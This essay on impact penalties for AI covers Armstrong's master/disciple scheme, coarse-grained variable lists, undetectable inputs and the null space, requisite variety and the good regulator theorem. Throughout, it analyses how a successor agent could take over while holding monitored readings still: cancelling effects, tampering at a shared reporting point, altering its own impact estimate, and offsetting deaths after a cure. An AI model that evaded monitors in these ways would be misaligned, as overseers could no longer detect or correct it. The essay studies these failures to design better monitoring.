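# Successor agents that leave every monitored quantity unchanged

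## What is the problem, and where did it come from?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial intelligence's objective, in proportion to how much the AI changes the world. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people value, so a powerful system with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, might destroy many valuable things that the goal leaves out. If the system also loses points for changing things, it should make a few paperclips and stop. This requires a way to measure change. In an early proposal from 2012, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested using a very long list of ordinary quantities. In the same post, he objected that the AI might build a second AI that transforms the world while keeping everything on the list roughly where it would have been anyway.

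Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, imagined a superintelligent AI, the master, that can act only once, by writing the source code of another AI, the disciple, which then acts in the world. As the code travels down a wire, a random event X either leaves it intact (X = 1) or erases it (X = 0). The designers make X = 1 very likely, and the unlikely case X = 0 supplies a world for comparison. Because X = 0 is a definite physical event, the master can assign probabilities to what follows it, whereas the question of what would have happened if nobody had built the disciple is murky. Armstrong admitted that the master would still need a good picture of what exists and a way to locate X within it, but he thought these problems were much simpler than those other treatments of the counterfactual would face.

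The master in the example values paperclips only up to a thousand, and the disciple operates in an open factory with no other precautions. Because of this limit, a disciple that seized the planet could add very little to the master's score (perhaps a bit more certainty that the thousand clips exist), so even a modest penalty ought to outweigh the gain.

### Agents, rewards and baselines

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives definitions that are standard enough to use throughout. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, which assigns a probability to each available action given any history so far. A reward is a number attached to a state of the environment that represents how much the designer likes that state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time,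 with later ones counting for less. Since the future is uncertain, we compare policies by their expected return, which weights each possible return by its probability. For example, a policy with an even chance of returning 10 or 0 has an expected return of 5. Armstrong instead uses a utility function, which scores a whole outcome at once, and the agent maximises the expected value of this function in the same way.

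A baseline is the course of events against which one compares the agent's actions. Marklund and colleagues model it by giving the environment a separate set of probabilities for how it develops when nobody deploys an agent, and they count an agent as detrimental if it does worse than this baseline. An impact penalty measures only how far the world has moved from the baseline, not whether the move was for the better, so an agent loses points for curing malaria just as it does for causing a famine.

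*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) distinguishes three possible baselines: the state in which the agent started, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the world as it would be if the agent did nothing from now on. Armstrong's X = 0 world is the second kind. The choice of baseline affects what an agent gains by undoing its own effects.

### The list of measurements

The master has to estimate how much the worlds with X = 1 differ from those with X = 0. Comparing complete worlds one at a time doesn't help, because every fully described world either contains the active disciple or does not. A world that is likely under X = 1 therefore has a probability of practically zero under X = 0, and vice versa, so even the most timid disciple counts as making the greatest possible difference. Armstrong proposed coarse-graining, which means treating two worlds as the same when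 they agree on a chosen set of features and measuring only how the probability of each such group shifts.

He proposed using a huge and deliberately miscellaneous set of measurements as the features. His examples include the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses, the pesticide used on strawberries, and the number of lolcats (captioned cat pictures) that people view each minute. Few of these matter much in themselves, but he hoped that a disciple running amok would almost inevitably disturb some of them. For example, if it killed everyone in a city, the city would stop pumping sewage.

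The master estimates the probability of a group of worlds given X = 1, then given X = 0, and only then takes the difference. The order matters because weather is chaotic. The disciple's mere existence will probably shift a hurricane somewhere, and the master can predict this but not where the hurricane will strike. Unpredictable hurricanes therefore contribute about equally to both estimates and cancel in the subtraction. If the master instead estimated the difference between the two worlds directly, it would count the shifted hurricane, and every disciple would look like a disaster.

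Armstrong then acknowledged that the method was "by no means a fool-proof" one, because the disciple could in theory take over the cosmos with little difference in GDP or lolcat views. He did not say how it might do so. He argued that the more measurements there are, and the more varied the ways of estimating them, the more likely the master is to decide that a takeover is not worth the risk and settle for a disciple that makes a few thousand paperclips. This argument depends on how difficult it would be to take over while barely changing the measurements, and Armstrong had no figures for that.

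Armstrong had said that a disciple *could* hold the measurements still while doing something enormous. One commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* went further and argued that the penalty would create a reason to do so. A master penalised in this way, the commenter argued, would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto its old coarse-grained path. Armstrong's claim might well be true even if the commenter's is false.

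In a follow-up post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong (2013) picked out another of his 2012 suggestions, rather than the list, as the most promising. It measures how informative X is about the future compared with the AI's other evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, listed the general aim as an open problem in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, under the name "domesticity". The agenda explained that "low impact" is awkward to specify because the AI's own memory is a physical object, so it cannot compute anything without affecting the physical world, and because its behaviour influences its programmers, who influence everything else.

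### Quantities and readings

Armstrong's remark about the cosmos covers two different cases. A disciple might keep the quantities themselves unchanged, so that national output is what it would have been and the sewage still flows. Or it might keep only the readings unchanged, so that whatever instrument or report the AI uses to track GDP keeps delivering the expected figure while the economy does something else. Armstrong thought the second case more plausible, which makes sense because keeping a country's output on course requires steering the work of millions of people, whereas a published figure passes through one statistical office and perhaps a single cable.

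The same incentive appears wherever designers score an agent on what it observes. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* notes that agents that score very well are likely to be those that seize control of their observation channel, rather than those that bring about the conditions the observations were supposed to indicate.

The remedies also differ. Armstrong suggested two against false readings: estimating each quantity in several independent ways, so that a disciple would have to corrupt all the estimates consistently, or building an AI whose beliefs are about the state of the world rather than the output of an instrument. Both seem sensible, but neither helps against a disciple that leaves the quantities truly unchanged, because even a perfect instrument would then correctly show no change.

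### The penalty written out

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the mathematical version. Later work usually dates the paper to 2017, when Armstrong (2017) announced it in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* as a write-up of the various earlier proposals. This version drops the master and disciple, and X is now the signal that turns on the AI itself. The signal is sent through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it, and ¬X ("not X") means that the gas blocked the signal and the AI stayed off. Any successor the AI builds is a consequence of X, so in principle the penalty covers what the successor does as well as what the AI does itself.

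The AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the ordinary goal (filter the spam, cure the cancer), R measures impact, and μ is a number that sets how heavily impact counts. Armstrong and Levinstein put a ceiling on u and want performance near the ceiling to be fairly easy, for the reason that applied to the thousand paperclips.

To define R they choose a long list of variables. For any possible world w, the world vector V_w is the list of values that the variables take in w, with continuous quantities such as air pressure sorted into bins. Two worlds count as equivalent when their vectors are identical, and a set of equivalent worlds is a cell. The penalty is then

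R = max over w of | P(V_w given X) − P(V_w given ¬X) |

or, in words, the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any one cell.

This example uses a list of two yes/no variables, loosely based on the paper's examples: whether the Shanghai stock exchange closes higher on a certain day, and whether the air pressure in Dhaka is above a certain level. These give four possible combinations, or cells. The probabilities below are invented.

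| Cell | AI off | AI on, modest plan | AI on, transformed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai up, pressure high | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Shanghai up, pressure low | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Shanghai down, pressure high | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shanghai down, pressure low | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| **R** | | **0.02** | **0** |

Under the modest plan, the four probabilities change by 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.01. R is the largest of these, 0.02. If μ is 10 and the AI fully achieves its goal (u = 1), its total score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

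Now suppose the AI instead builds a successor that takes control of every government on Earth but leaves the probability of each Shanghai and Dhaka outcome unchanged. Every probability matches the "AI off" column, so R is zero and the total score is 1, which beats the modest plan. This happens because each cell contains *all* the worlds that agree on the two variables, both ordinary and transformed. Turning the AI on shifts the 0.40 in the first row from almost entirely ordinary worlds to worlds that the successor governs, but the formula uses only the cell's total, which stays the same.

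The condition R = 0 requires the successor to preserve the probability of every combination of outcomes, but not to hold the Shanghai exchange at a particular closing figure. Preserving the probabilities for each quantity separately is not enough, because the agent could still change how the quantities are related. With the AI off, Shanghai closes up with probability 0.70 and the pressure is high with probability 0.60. An agent could preserve both of those figures but make the two variables independent of each other. The cells would then become 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, and R would again be 0.02.

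### What the long list is supposed to do

Armstrong and Levinstein ask for millions if not billions of variables, as diverse as possible, which is why that section of their paper is titled "Twenty billion questions". To the Dhaka and Shanghai examples they add the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io. They concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set the variables to any values it chose. The variables are meant to expose the AI earlier, while it is still gaining power and can't yet keep all of them from shifting.

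The list therefore needs to include something that an AI cannot avoid disturbing in the early stages of acquiring power, but it need not describe everything valuable about the world. It must also include the pressure and the closing prices at many points in time. If it recorded only the state of affairs in fifty years' time, an AI could throw the world into confusion next week and tidy up before then without penalty.

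Armstrong and Levinstein also argue from the number of cells, which is 2ⁿ for *n* yes/no variables. Two variables give 4 cells, ten give 1,024, and three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of particles in the reachable universe. Since the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once, they expect the difficulty of getting around the list to grow fairly rapidly as variables are added.

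The number of cells does grow, but this is less reassuring than it first appears, because an agent only has to hold the variables still, and these increase one at a time. Many variables also move together, so an agent can keep a hundred of a city's statistics on course just by leaving the city alone.

Taking the maximum causes another problem. When there are many cells, each starts with a very small probability, so even a large effect can change each probability only slightly. Take ten independent yes/no variables, each as likely to be yes as no. Each of the 1,024 cells has a probability of about 0.001. If an AI forces the first variable to be "yes", half the cells double in probability and the other half fall to zero, so R is about 0.001. That is a twentieth of the penalty for the modest plan above, although this AI has completely fixed one of the quantities on the list. Armstrong's 2012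 version summed the differences over all the cells, which would give 1 here. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of their maximum could work as well, and this example suggests that a long list would need one.

Choosing the variables is also a problem. Some have to be left out because they are too closely tied to X. The AI's own electricity consumption, for example, differs between the two cases however well the AI behaves, though the whole county's consumption might be usable if the AI's share is lost in the noise. Variables can't be chosen by physical size either. Naiff and Goel describe an AI which notices that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that this will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace far less mass. A list that ranks those two outcomes correctly already contains a lot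 of information about what people care about, and the appeal of the low-impact approach was that it avoided having to supply that information.

### Who takes the readings

In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, nobody measures the variables. The AI makes its own best estimate of R before it acts, so it is also the monitor. This saves a great deal of instrumentation, and it means the penalty covers only the changes that the AI can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein want this for accidental effects. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently as a result and swings an election. They don't want to count that as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it.

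They also accept loose definitions of the monitored variables. The closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes out along a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange the wire might carry noise, but it would still sort worlds into cells, and with enough such variables the precise meaning of each hardly matters. This seems right for an AI that changes things by accident. It looks weaker for a successor that deliberately keeps the listed variables unchanged, because the signal is a reading rather than the quantity itself, and it can stay the same after the exchange has closed for good.

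An even more direct route is to change the estimate itself. Armstrong and Levinstein list as one known issue that R depends on the AI's own probability calculations, and they ask what would happen if the AI modified itself and changed those calculations. They suggest that an AI committed to low impact should make sure its future versions share the commitment, but they do not find this argument fully reassuring. They also want the designers to define the calculations abstractly rather than as the output of a particular box, since a box can be physically modified. Even then, they add, it might not always be clear how the AI is defining them. Naiff and Goel, restating the measure, assume in a footnote that the agent does not tamper with its own model of the world.

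### The same structure today

μ is also hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI begins to act, but they warned that a single reduction might take the AI from inactive to dangerous. They also suggested other definitions of impact, including one based on whether anyone could later detect that the AI had been switched on. Later researchers have mostly moved from lists of quantities to penalties on changes in an agent's ability to achieve various goals.

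*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents and adjusts the weight automatically. A group of overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules, scores each action that a stronger agent proposes, along with a cautious default action such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ is the sum, over all the overseers, of the gap between the two scores. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U here is the agent's own rating of the action. The weight λ corresponds to μ. It rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one, which holds the long-run rate of harm to a target that the user sets. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that Overman and Bayati had deliberately made hostile, and the rate of violations was close to the target.

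This is a real advance on tuning μ by hand, and it shows that a penalty built from a list can restrain a capable system in practice. The method works because a large enough λ drives the agent back to the default action, which Overman and Bayati prove under mild conditions. But the penalty still depends on the list, so any such proof has to exclude the case where every overseer gives an action the same score as the default. Δ is then zero, so the penalty is zero however high λ is set, and it won't stop an agent that prefers that action.

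## Can an agent change the world greatly while every measured quantity stays the same?

In a linear system, an agent can change the world greatly without changing any measured quantity whenever it has more independent ways to act than the monitor has measurements. A system is linear if pushing a lever twice as hard doubles the effect, and pushing two levers together produces the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an agent has m levers and a monitor takes p measurements. Keeping each measurement constant imposes one equation on the lever settings, so keeping them all constant imposes p equations on m unknowns. At least m − p independent combinations of levers satisfy every equation, and the agent can use these without changing any measurement.

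For example, take three levers a, b and c, and two measurements. One measurement changes by a + b and the other by b + c. Setting a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1 changes neither measurement, and neither does setting a = 1,000, b = −1,000 and c = 1,000. Mathematicians call the set of all such settings the null space of the measurement map. It contains every multiple of anything in it, so only the strength of the levers limits the size of the hidden change.

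The figure m − p is a minimum. If a third measurement always equals the sum of the other two, it adds no new equation and leaves just as much hidden. The amount hidden depends on the rank of the map, which is the number of measurements that carry independent information.

Not every hidden combination matters, since two levers might cancel each other's effects everywhere, like a tap and a drain on the same tank. In a linear system, a valued quantity is safe from hidden combinations exactly when it is a weighted sum of the measured quantities. In the example, a − c is safe because it equals the first measurement minus the second, but a + c is not, since it rises by 2 under the setting (1, −1, 1). A defender therefore doesn't have to measure everything, but does have to know which quantities people value.

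### Adding time

The count above treats the measurements as a single snapshot. In most systems effects spread, so a change that no sensor picks up today may reach one next week. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out what can stay hidden from a monitor that keeps watching and knows exactly how the system works. They had sabotage of power grids and water networks in mind, but their mathematics covers any unknown input, including an accidental fault. Written in time steps, the model is

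x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

where x lists all the quantities in the system, u lists the unknown inputs and y lists the readings. The matrix A describes how the quantities affect one another from one step to the next, B describes where the inputs act, C describes what the sensors measure, and D describes any direct tampering with the readings.

An input u is undetectable if the readings y match, at every time t, the readings from some run without the input. In symbols, y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) for some starting states x₁ and x₂. The starting states may differ because the monitor may not have access to the system's starting state. A monitor that does have access to it can therefore detect some inputs that are undetectable under this definition.

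Because the system is linear, subtracting one run from the other gives a run in which every reading is zero while the state still moves. Control theorists call this leftover motion the zero dynamics. The output-nulling subspace is the set of starting states from which some input can hold every reading at zero forever. To stay hidden, an agent has to keep the state inside this subspace.

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an undetectable input exists exactly when there are a number s, a set of lever settings g and a state x other than zero such that

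(sI − A)x − Bg = 0 and Cx + Dg = 0

where I is the identity matrix. The left-hand equation means that if the system starts at x, and the agent applies g, then sg, then s²g and so on, the state simply grows or shrinks by a factor of s at each step without changing its proportions. The right-hand equation means that this pattern produces no reading. If s is larger than 1, the hidden state grows exponentially.

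If the system has n quantities, these conditions give n + p equations for the n + m unknowns in x and g. When there are more levers than sensors (m > p), a solution exists for every value of s, provided that the levers have independent effects. Watching over time therefore does not make up for having too few sensors. With as many sensors as levers, solutions usually exist only for a few special values of s, called invariant zeros. With more sensors than levers, there are usually none.

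Detection also depends heavily on how the monitor uses its readings. A static monitor checks only whether readings taken at the same moment are consistent with one another. It cannot detect any input that acts on the state, because true readings of a changed state are still consistent. A dynamic monitor also uses A to check whether later readings could have followed from earlier ones, which makes undetectable inputs much rarer.

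Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that making a monitor active, by having it inject a test signal of its own, does not improve detection in the worst case. The effects of the test signal and a hidden input add together, so the system responds to the test signal in the same way whether or not a hidden input is present, and the response carries no information about that input. Test signals do expose the cruder trick of replaying old readings, because an old recording contains no response to a new signal.

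### A two-variable example

The smallest interesting case has two quantities:

x1(k+1) = x1(k) + x2(k) + u1(k)

x2(k+1) = x2(k) + u2(k)

Both quantities start at 0 and the monitor reads only x1. One agent sets u2 = 1 at every step, so x2 rises by 1 each time. Since x2 feeds into x1, the reading would soon change. A helper therefore sets u1 = −x2, which exactly cancels x2's effect on x1. The reading stays at 0 forever, while x2 and the size of the helper's input grow without limit.

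Now suppose the helper can push with a force of at most 10.

| Step | x2 | Helper's push (capped) | Reading with capped helper | Reading with no helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 45 |
| 11 | 11 | −10 | 0 | 55 |
| 12 | 12 | −10 | 1 | 66 |
| 13 | 13 | −10 | 3 | 78 |
| 15 | 15 | −10 | 10 | 105 |

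At step 11 the helper needs a push of 11 but has only 10, so the reading first moves at step 12. Without the helper, the reading would have moved at step 2. The cap limits the size of the hidden change rather than how long it can last. If the first agent stopped when x2 reached 10, the helper could keep pushing at −10 and the reading would stay at 0 indefinitely.

The example has two levers and one measurement, so by the counting argument it has at least one hidden direction, which is x2. Hiding x2 requires the helper's lever. If u2 were the only lever, x1 could stay at 0 only if x2 were also 0, because any other value of x2 would change x1 at the next step. A monitor that read x1 and understood the system could therefore detect the first agent acting alone.

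### Which extra sensors close the gap?

A sensor on x2 would read 1 at step 1, and a sensor on the helper's push would read −1, so either would reveal the change immediately. With either sensor added, no combination of u1 and u2 could change the system while leaving every reading at zero. A second sensor on x1 would also bring the number of measurements to two, but it wouldn't help because it would measure the same thing as the first.

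The general property is strong observability, which means that someone can work out the state from the readings without knowing the inputs. Ordinary observability requires only that someone who knows all the inputs can do this. The two-variable system is observable, because x2 is the change in x1 minus the helper's push, but it is not strongly observable when the monitor reads only x1. In terms of the conditions above, strong observability means that no solution with a non-zero x exists for any s.

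A defender who can't achieve this can at least make hiding take more work. Pasqualetti and colleagues give a formula for the smallest number of points an agent would have to interfere with to remain undetected, where a point is either a place in the system or an individual reading. The defender can use this number to compare sets of sensors. Finding out who or what is responsible takes about twice the protection, because a monitor can always identify interference at k points only if it can detect interference at any 2k points.

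One safe way to detect interference in a network is to put sensors on every neighbour of every node where it might enter. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Geometrical Characterization of Sensor Placement for Cone-Invariant and Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that this may take too many sensors to afford or install. They study systems whose state always stays within a certain region; for example, stocks and populations cannot fall below zero. This restriction helps the defender, because an attacker cannot hide by using an input that would require an impossible state. The researchers calculate which locations are vulnerable and where a minimal number of sensors would cover them, and they illustrate the method on a simulated small power network.

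The sensor on the helper's push has a counterpart in recent engineering work. In *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior*, Behnia, Talebi and Abdollahi (2025) feed a system's output into a model of the system and its controller, then compare the input the model computes with the input the real system receives. The difference shrinks to zero if nobody is interfering, but if somebody is, it converges to the interfering signal even though the output looks normal. They prove this under conditions on how smoothly the system behaves and how strongly its controller stabilises it, and simulate it on a four-tank system.

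Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, likewise found that a detector based on inputs is more capable than one based on outputs alone. Their explanation is that interference and ordinary uncertainty about the plant fall in different parts of the combined space of inputs and outputs, but looking at the outputs alone mixes them up.

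This seems the most useful lesson for a monitor, since holding a quantity still takes effort and that effort can be measured. But the monitor has to know where the effort would be applied. A factory has a fixed set of pumps and valves, and engineers can put a meter on each. An agent in the open world might find or build levers that nobody has listed, which raises m without raising p.

### Why exact cancelling is difficult

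The helper above cancels perfectly because it has the exact coefficients. Suppose instead that each unit of x2 adds 1.01 to x1 at every step, while the helper still assumes that it adds 1. Each step then adds an uncancelled hundredth of x2 to the reading. These errors accumulate, and the reading passes 1 at step 15.

A helper that also watches x1 and subtracts whatever it finds there does considerably better, because the leaks no longer accumulate. The reading is now a hundredth of the previous value of x2, so it doesn't reach 1 until step 101. The error is small but still proportional to the hidden change, so a monitor that can detect a reading of 0.1 would catch this helper when x2 reached about 10.

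Behnia and colleagues describe the same contrast in the engineering literature. Exact cancelling needs an exact model, which nobody outside a simulation is likely to have. A more robust version needs only an approximate model. Under certain stability conditions, it keeps the output within a chosen small distance of its target until the hidden part of the system has reached the state the interfering agent wants. They also note that an input designed on a linear approximation may not stay hidden when the real system is non-linear. Economies and ecosystems are non-linear, so a combination of levers that cancels today might stop cancelling once the hidden change becomes large.

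This protects a monitor less as the agent's model improves. An agent that watches the system for long enough could learn that the coefficient is 1.01, and the residue would shrink. Model error is therefore a less reliable obstacle for a very capable agent than for a clumsy one, even though the capable agent is the greater safety concern.

Noise can help or hinder a monitor. If random shocks strike x2 and the helper learns of each one a step late, the shock reaches x1 before the helper can respond. But a monitor of a noisy system must also tolerate small movements in the reading, or it would raise the alarm constantly. Pasqualetti and colleagues remark that an input that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and that with noise an input can also go undetected because its effects look like noise. The theory of hidden messages addresses how small a statistical trace a monitor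 can detect.

### The price of holding many quantities still

The two-variable helper has one quantity to regulate. The classical result on what regulation requires in general comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents it as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturber picks a row. A regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always picks the same column gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

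With r rows (disturbances) and c columns (responses), the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. No column repeats an outcome, so the regulator must use a different column for each row in which it produces the same outcome. It can therefore produce any one outcome in at most c rows. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, there will be at least three different outcomes whatever the regulator does.

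Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Taking logarithms gives V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_O, V_D and V_R are the variety of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short reference article, adds a term K for passive buffering, which gives V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − K. A passive buffer, such as a tortoise's shell, absorbs some of the disturbance without any response.

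He also proved a version that accounts for how often each disturbance occurs. It uses entropy, H, which measures in bits how unpredictable a quantity is. The combined entropy of the disturbance D and the response R is H(R) plus the uncertainty about D that remains once R is known. In place of the no-repeats assumption, he assumed that, for a given response, the outcome E is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. It follows that H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), whether or not the disturbance completely determines the regulator's response.

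For a long list of quantities, this requirement is real but fairly moderate. A regulator that protects a thousand yes/no quantities against a thousand independent disturbances needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different responses, which is exactly the number that a thousand two-way switches provide. Measured in bits, the number of responses needed grows only in proportion to the number of disturbances.

It may also be much smaller than the length of the list. The regulator doesn't have to correct quantities that the agent leaves alone, and the agent's side effects may be predictable. In the two-variable example, the disturbance runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. This sequence has no entropy, so a helper can cancel it by following a fixed timetable, without observing anything.

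Ashby's regulator is meant to keep a quantity constant, but a helper that cancels the agent's effects has to remove the agent's contribution while letting ordinary fluctuations through, which requires telling the two apart. Noise-cancelling headphones similarly block the drone of an engine but let voices through. If the agent's effects become entangled with the ordinary behaviour of markets or weather, separating them could be far harder than suppressing all fluctuations.

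### What information does the helper need?

Ashby argued that good regulation keeps information about a disturbance from reaching the regulated quantity. He compared two water baths exposed to the same heat and cold. The better bath is the one whose temperature record shows no trace of that exposure. Similarly, passengers with a good pilot can't tell whether it is gusty outside. The better the regulator, therefore, the less anyone can learn about the disturbance by monitoring only the regulated quantity.

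The information does go somewhere else, though. Ashby gives the example of a fencer who duels without armour and survives by parrying. The fencer's blood volume stays normal, as if there were no duel, but the eyes and muscles are extremely busy. A doctor who measured only blood volume would miss the fight, but anyone watching the sword arm would notice it immediately. This is the information-based argument for measuring the helper's effort.

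*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a theorem, published by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd in 2004, that puts a number on the information required. Let X be the initial state of some environment, A the action that a regulator takes, and ΔH the resulting fall in entropy. Then

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

Here ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction any regulator could achieve without observing X, and I(X;A) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the action provides about the state. Each bit of reduction beyond the blind maximum requires at least one bit of information about the environment.

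The post illustrates this with a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and the player enters a guess. The output is 00000 if the guess is right and the computer's string otherwise. The best blind guess lowers the output's entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94. Knowing one digit in advance lowers it to 4.85, and knowing all five lowers it to zero.

A helper that cancels unpredictable effects must have a source of information about them, and a defender could look for that source. But a helper working from a plan may not need one, and a blind policy can sometimes do very well, as earplugs do by blocking noise without detecting it.

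How the information arrives also matters. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) distinguishes regulation by error from regulation by cause. A cow's brain raises heat production when its blood temperature falls, but this reflex can't act until the blood has cooled a little. Normally the skin senses cold air first, and the body responds before the blood cools. The paper argues that regulation by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, whereas regulation by cause can in principle be perfect.

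In the two-variable system, a helper that saw only x1 and pushed back by the same amount would always be one step behind, and the reading would rise by 1 each step from step 2 onward. The helper that succeeded had access to x2, the cause. Keeping potential helpers ignorant of the cause would therefore be valuable, but it is not obvious how to do this when the agent causing the change also builds the helper.

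### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Conant and Ashby's main theorem appears to be a further obstacle. If every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, then an agent that kept the whole world's statistics on their expected course would need something like a model of the whole world. Building that model might take a lot of resources, and a monitor might be able to find it.

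The theorem does not support this. Conant and Ashby considered a system S and a regulator R that together determine an outcome Z, and they counted R as optimal if the entropy of Z is as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way, so its action is a function of that state. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever outcome was already more common. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest regulator uses only one of them. Conant and Ashby noted that other optimal regulators may exist which are not models in this sense, though they considered these unnecessarily complex.

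John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, called the paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he objected that "model" means very little here, since a device that merely copies its input to its output would count as one, however complicated the system. He also pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly.

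Wentworth's repair has two stages. In the first, an optimal regulator with imperfect information and no unnecessary variation behaves *as though* it worked out the probability of each possible state and then acted on those probabilities alone. To show that a regulator must actually store such probabilities, he needed four conditions: it makes optimal decisions, its information arrives in stages and must be kept until the decision, keeping information uses up resources, and later information determines which task it faces, from a range wide enough that every difference in the probabilities could matter.

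*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extended the as-though result to regulators that minimise entropy, a case Wentworth had left open, and to outcomes that are partly random. According to the post, such theorems describe only how a regulator's outputs relate to its inputs, not what is inside it. A commenter objected that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything, so a theorem that excludes thermostats has little to do with regulation.

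Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers all good regulators. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good joint states of the agent and its environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then always *interpret* the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But these beliefs depend on the interpretation as much as on the agent, and they may be trivial. For example, a doorstop satisfies the theorem because an observer can interpret it as permanently believing that the door is in an acceptable position.

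The helper in the two-variable example could be almost as simple. It could be a counter that goes up by one at each step and pushes by minus the number it shows. This keeps x1 at 0 as long as the first agent sticks to its schedule. Under the definition of Virgo and colleagues, the counter is a good regulator, and an observer can interpret a counter showing 7 as believing that x2 is 7. That model is correct but consists of one number. Wentworth's conditions do not require a richer model, because the counter has only one task.

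These results therefore set no general minimum on the size of the model an agent would need to hide a change. They do suggest that the model would have to be large when the effects to be cancelled are varied and the helper can't know in advance which of them it will face. A plan that transformed the world would very likely create such effects, if only because billions of people would react to it. But this is a judgement about the world that the good regulator theorem does not establish.

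### A thousand quantities at once

Suppose now that the helper holds each quantity on the list with probability 0.999. If there are 1,000 quantities and the failures are independent, it holds all of them with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 10,000 quantities, the probability is about 0.00005. To have a 99 per cent chance of holding 1,000 quantities, the helper would have to fail on each one only about once in 100,000 attempts. This is the best argument for a long list, because a helper with even a small chance of failing to cancel each quantity will almost certainly be exposed if there are enough of them.

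This result depends on the 1,000 quantities being independent. If they instead share a single cause, so that the helper either holds them all or loses them all, the probability that it holds them all is 0.999, the same as for one quantity. If they fall into 20 groups, each governed by its own cause, the probability is 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98, so monitoring all 1,000 gives only as much protection as monitoring 20 independent quantities.

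Shared causes also weaken the list in a second way, even against a helper that never fails. If 20 underlying factors determine all 1,000 quantities, the measurement map has a rank of at most 20, so at least m − 20 combinations are hidden, rather than m − 1,000. A list of 1,000 independent measurements might have completely constrained an agent with 50 independent levers, but this list would leave at least 30 combinations of those levers unmeasured.

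Closely related measurements still help against false readings, as Armstrong suggested, because even a static monitor will detect a reading that doesn't match the others. But they can't reveal a change in a direction that none of them measures, so a defender also needs measurements of different kinds.

Both fail if all the readings pass through one office, database or cable before they reach the monitor. An agent that controls this point can add a correction to every reading. In the notation of Pasqualetti and colleagues, the monitor receives Cx + Du, and the agent can always choose the tampering term Du to cancel any change the state produces in Cx. This works however numerous, varied and accurate the sensors are, and whatever the state is doing. The 1,000 separate chances of failure have become one, and adding another thousand sensors would not change this unless some of them reported by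 another route.

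## Does penalising change give an agent a reason to cancel its effects?

An impact penalty gives an agent a reason to cancel its own effects whenever doing so reduces the measured change. Researchers call this offsetting. *Low impact*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, gives the example of an AI asked to cure cancer while changing the world as little as possible. The AI measures change partly by the number of deaths each year, which a cure would lower, so after curing cancer it causes enough other deaths to keep that number constant.

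Suppose the cure saves ten million people a year. If the list includes total deaths, the cure alone counts as an enormous change, but the cure plus ten million killings counts as almost none. The AI doesn't need to falsify any readings, because the total stays the same.

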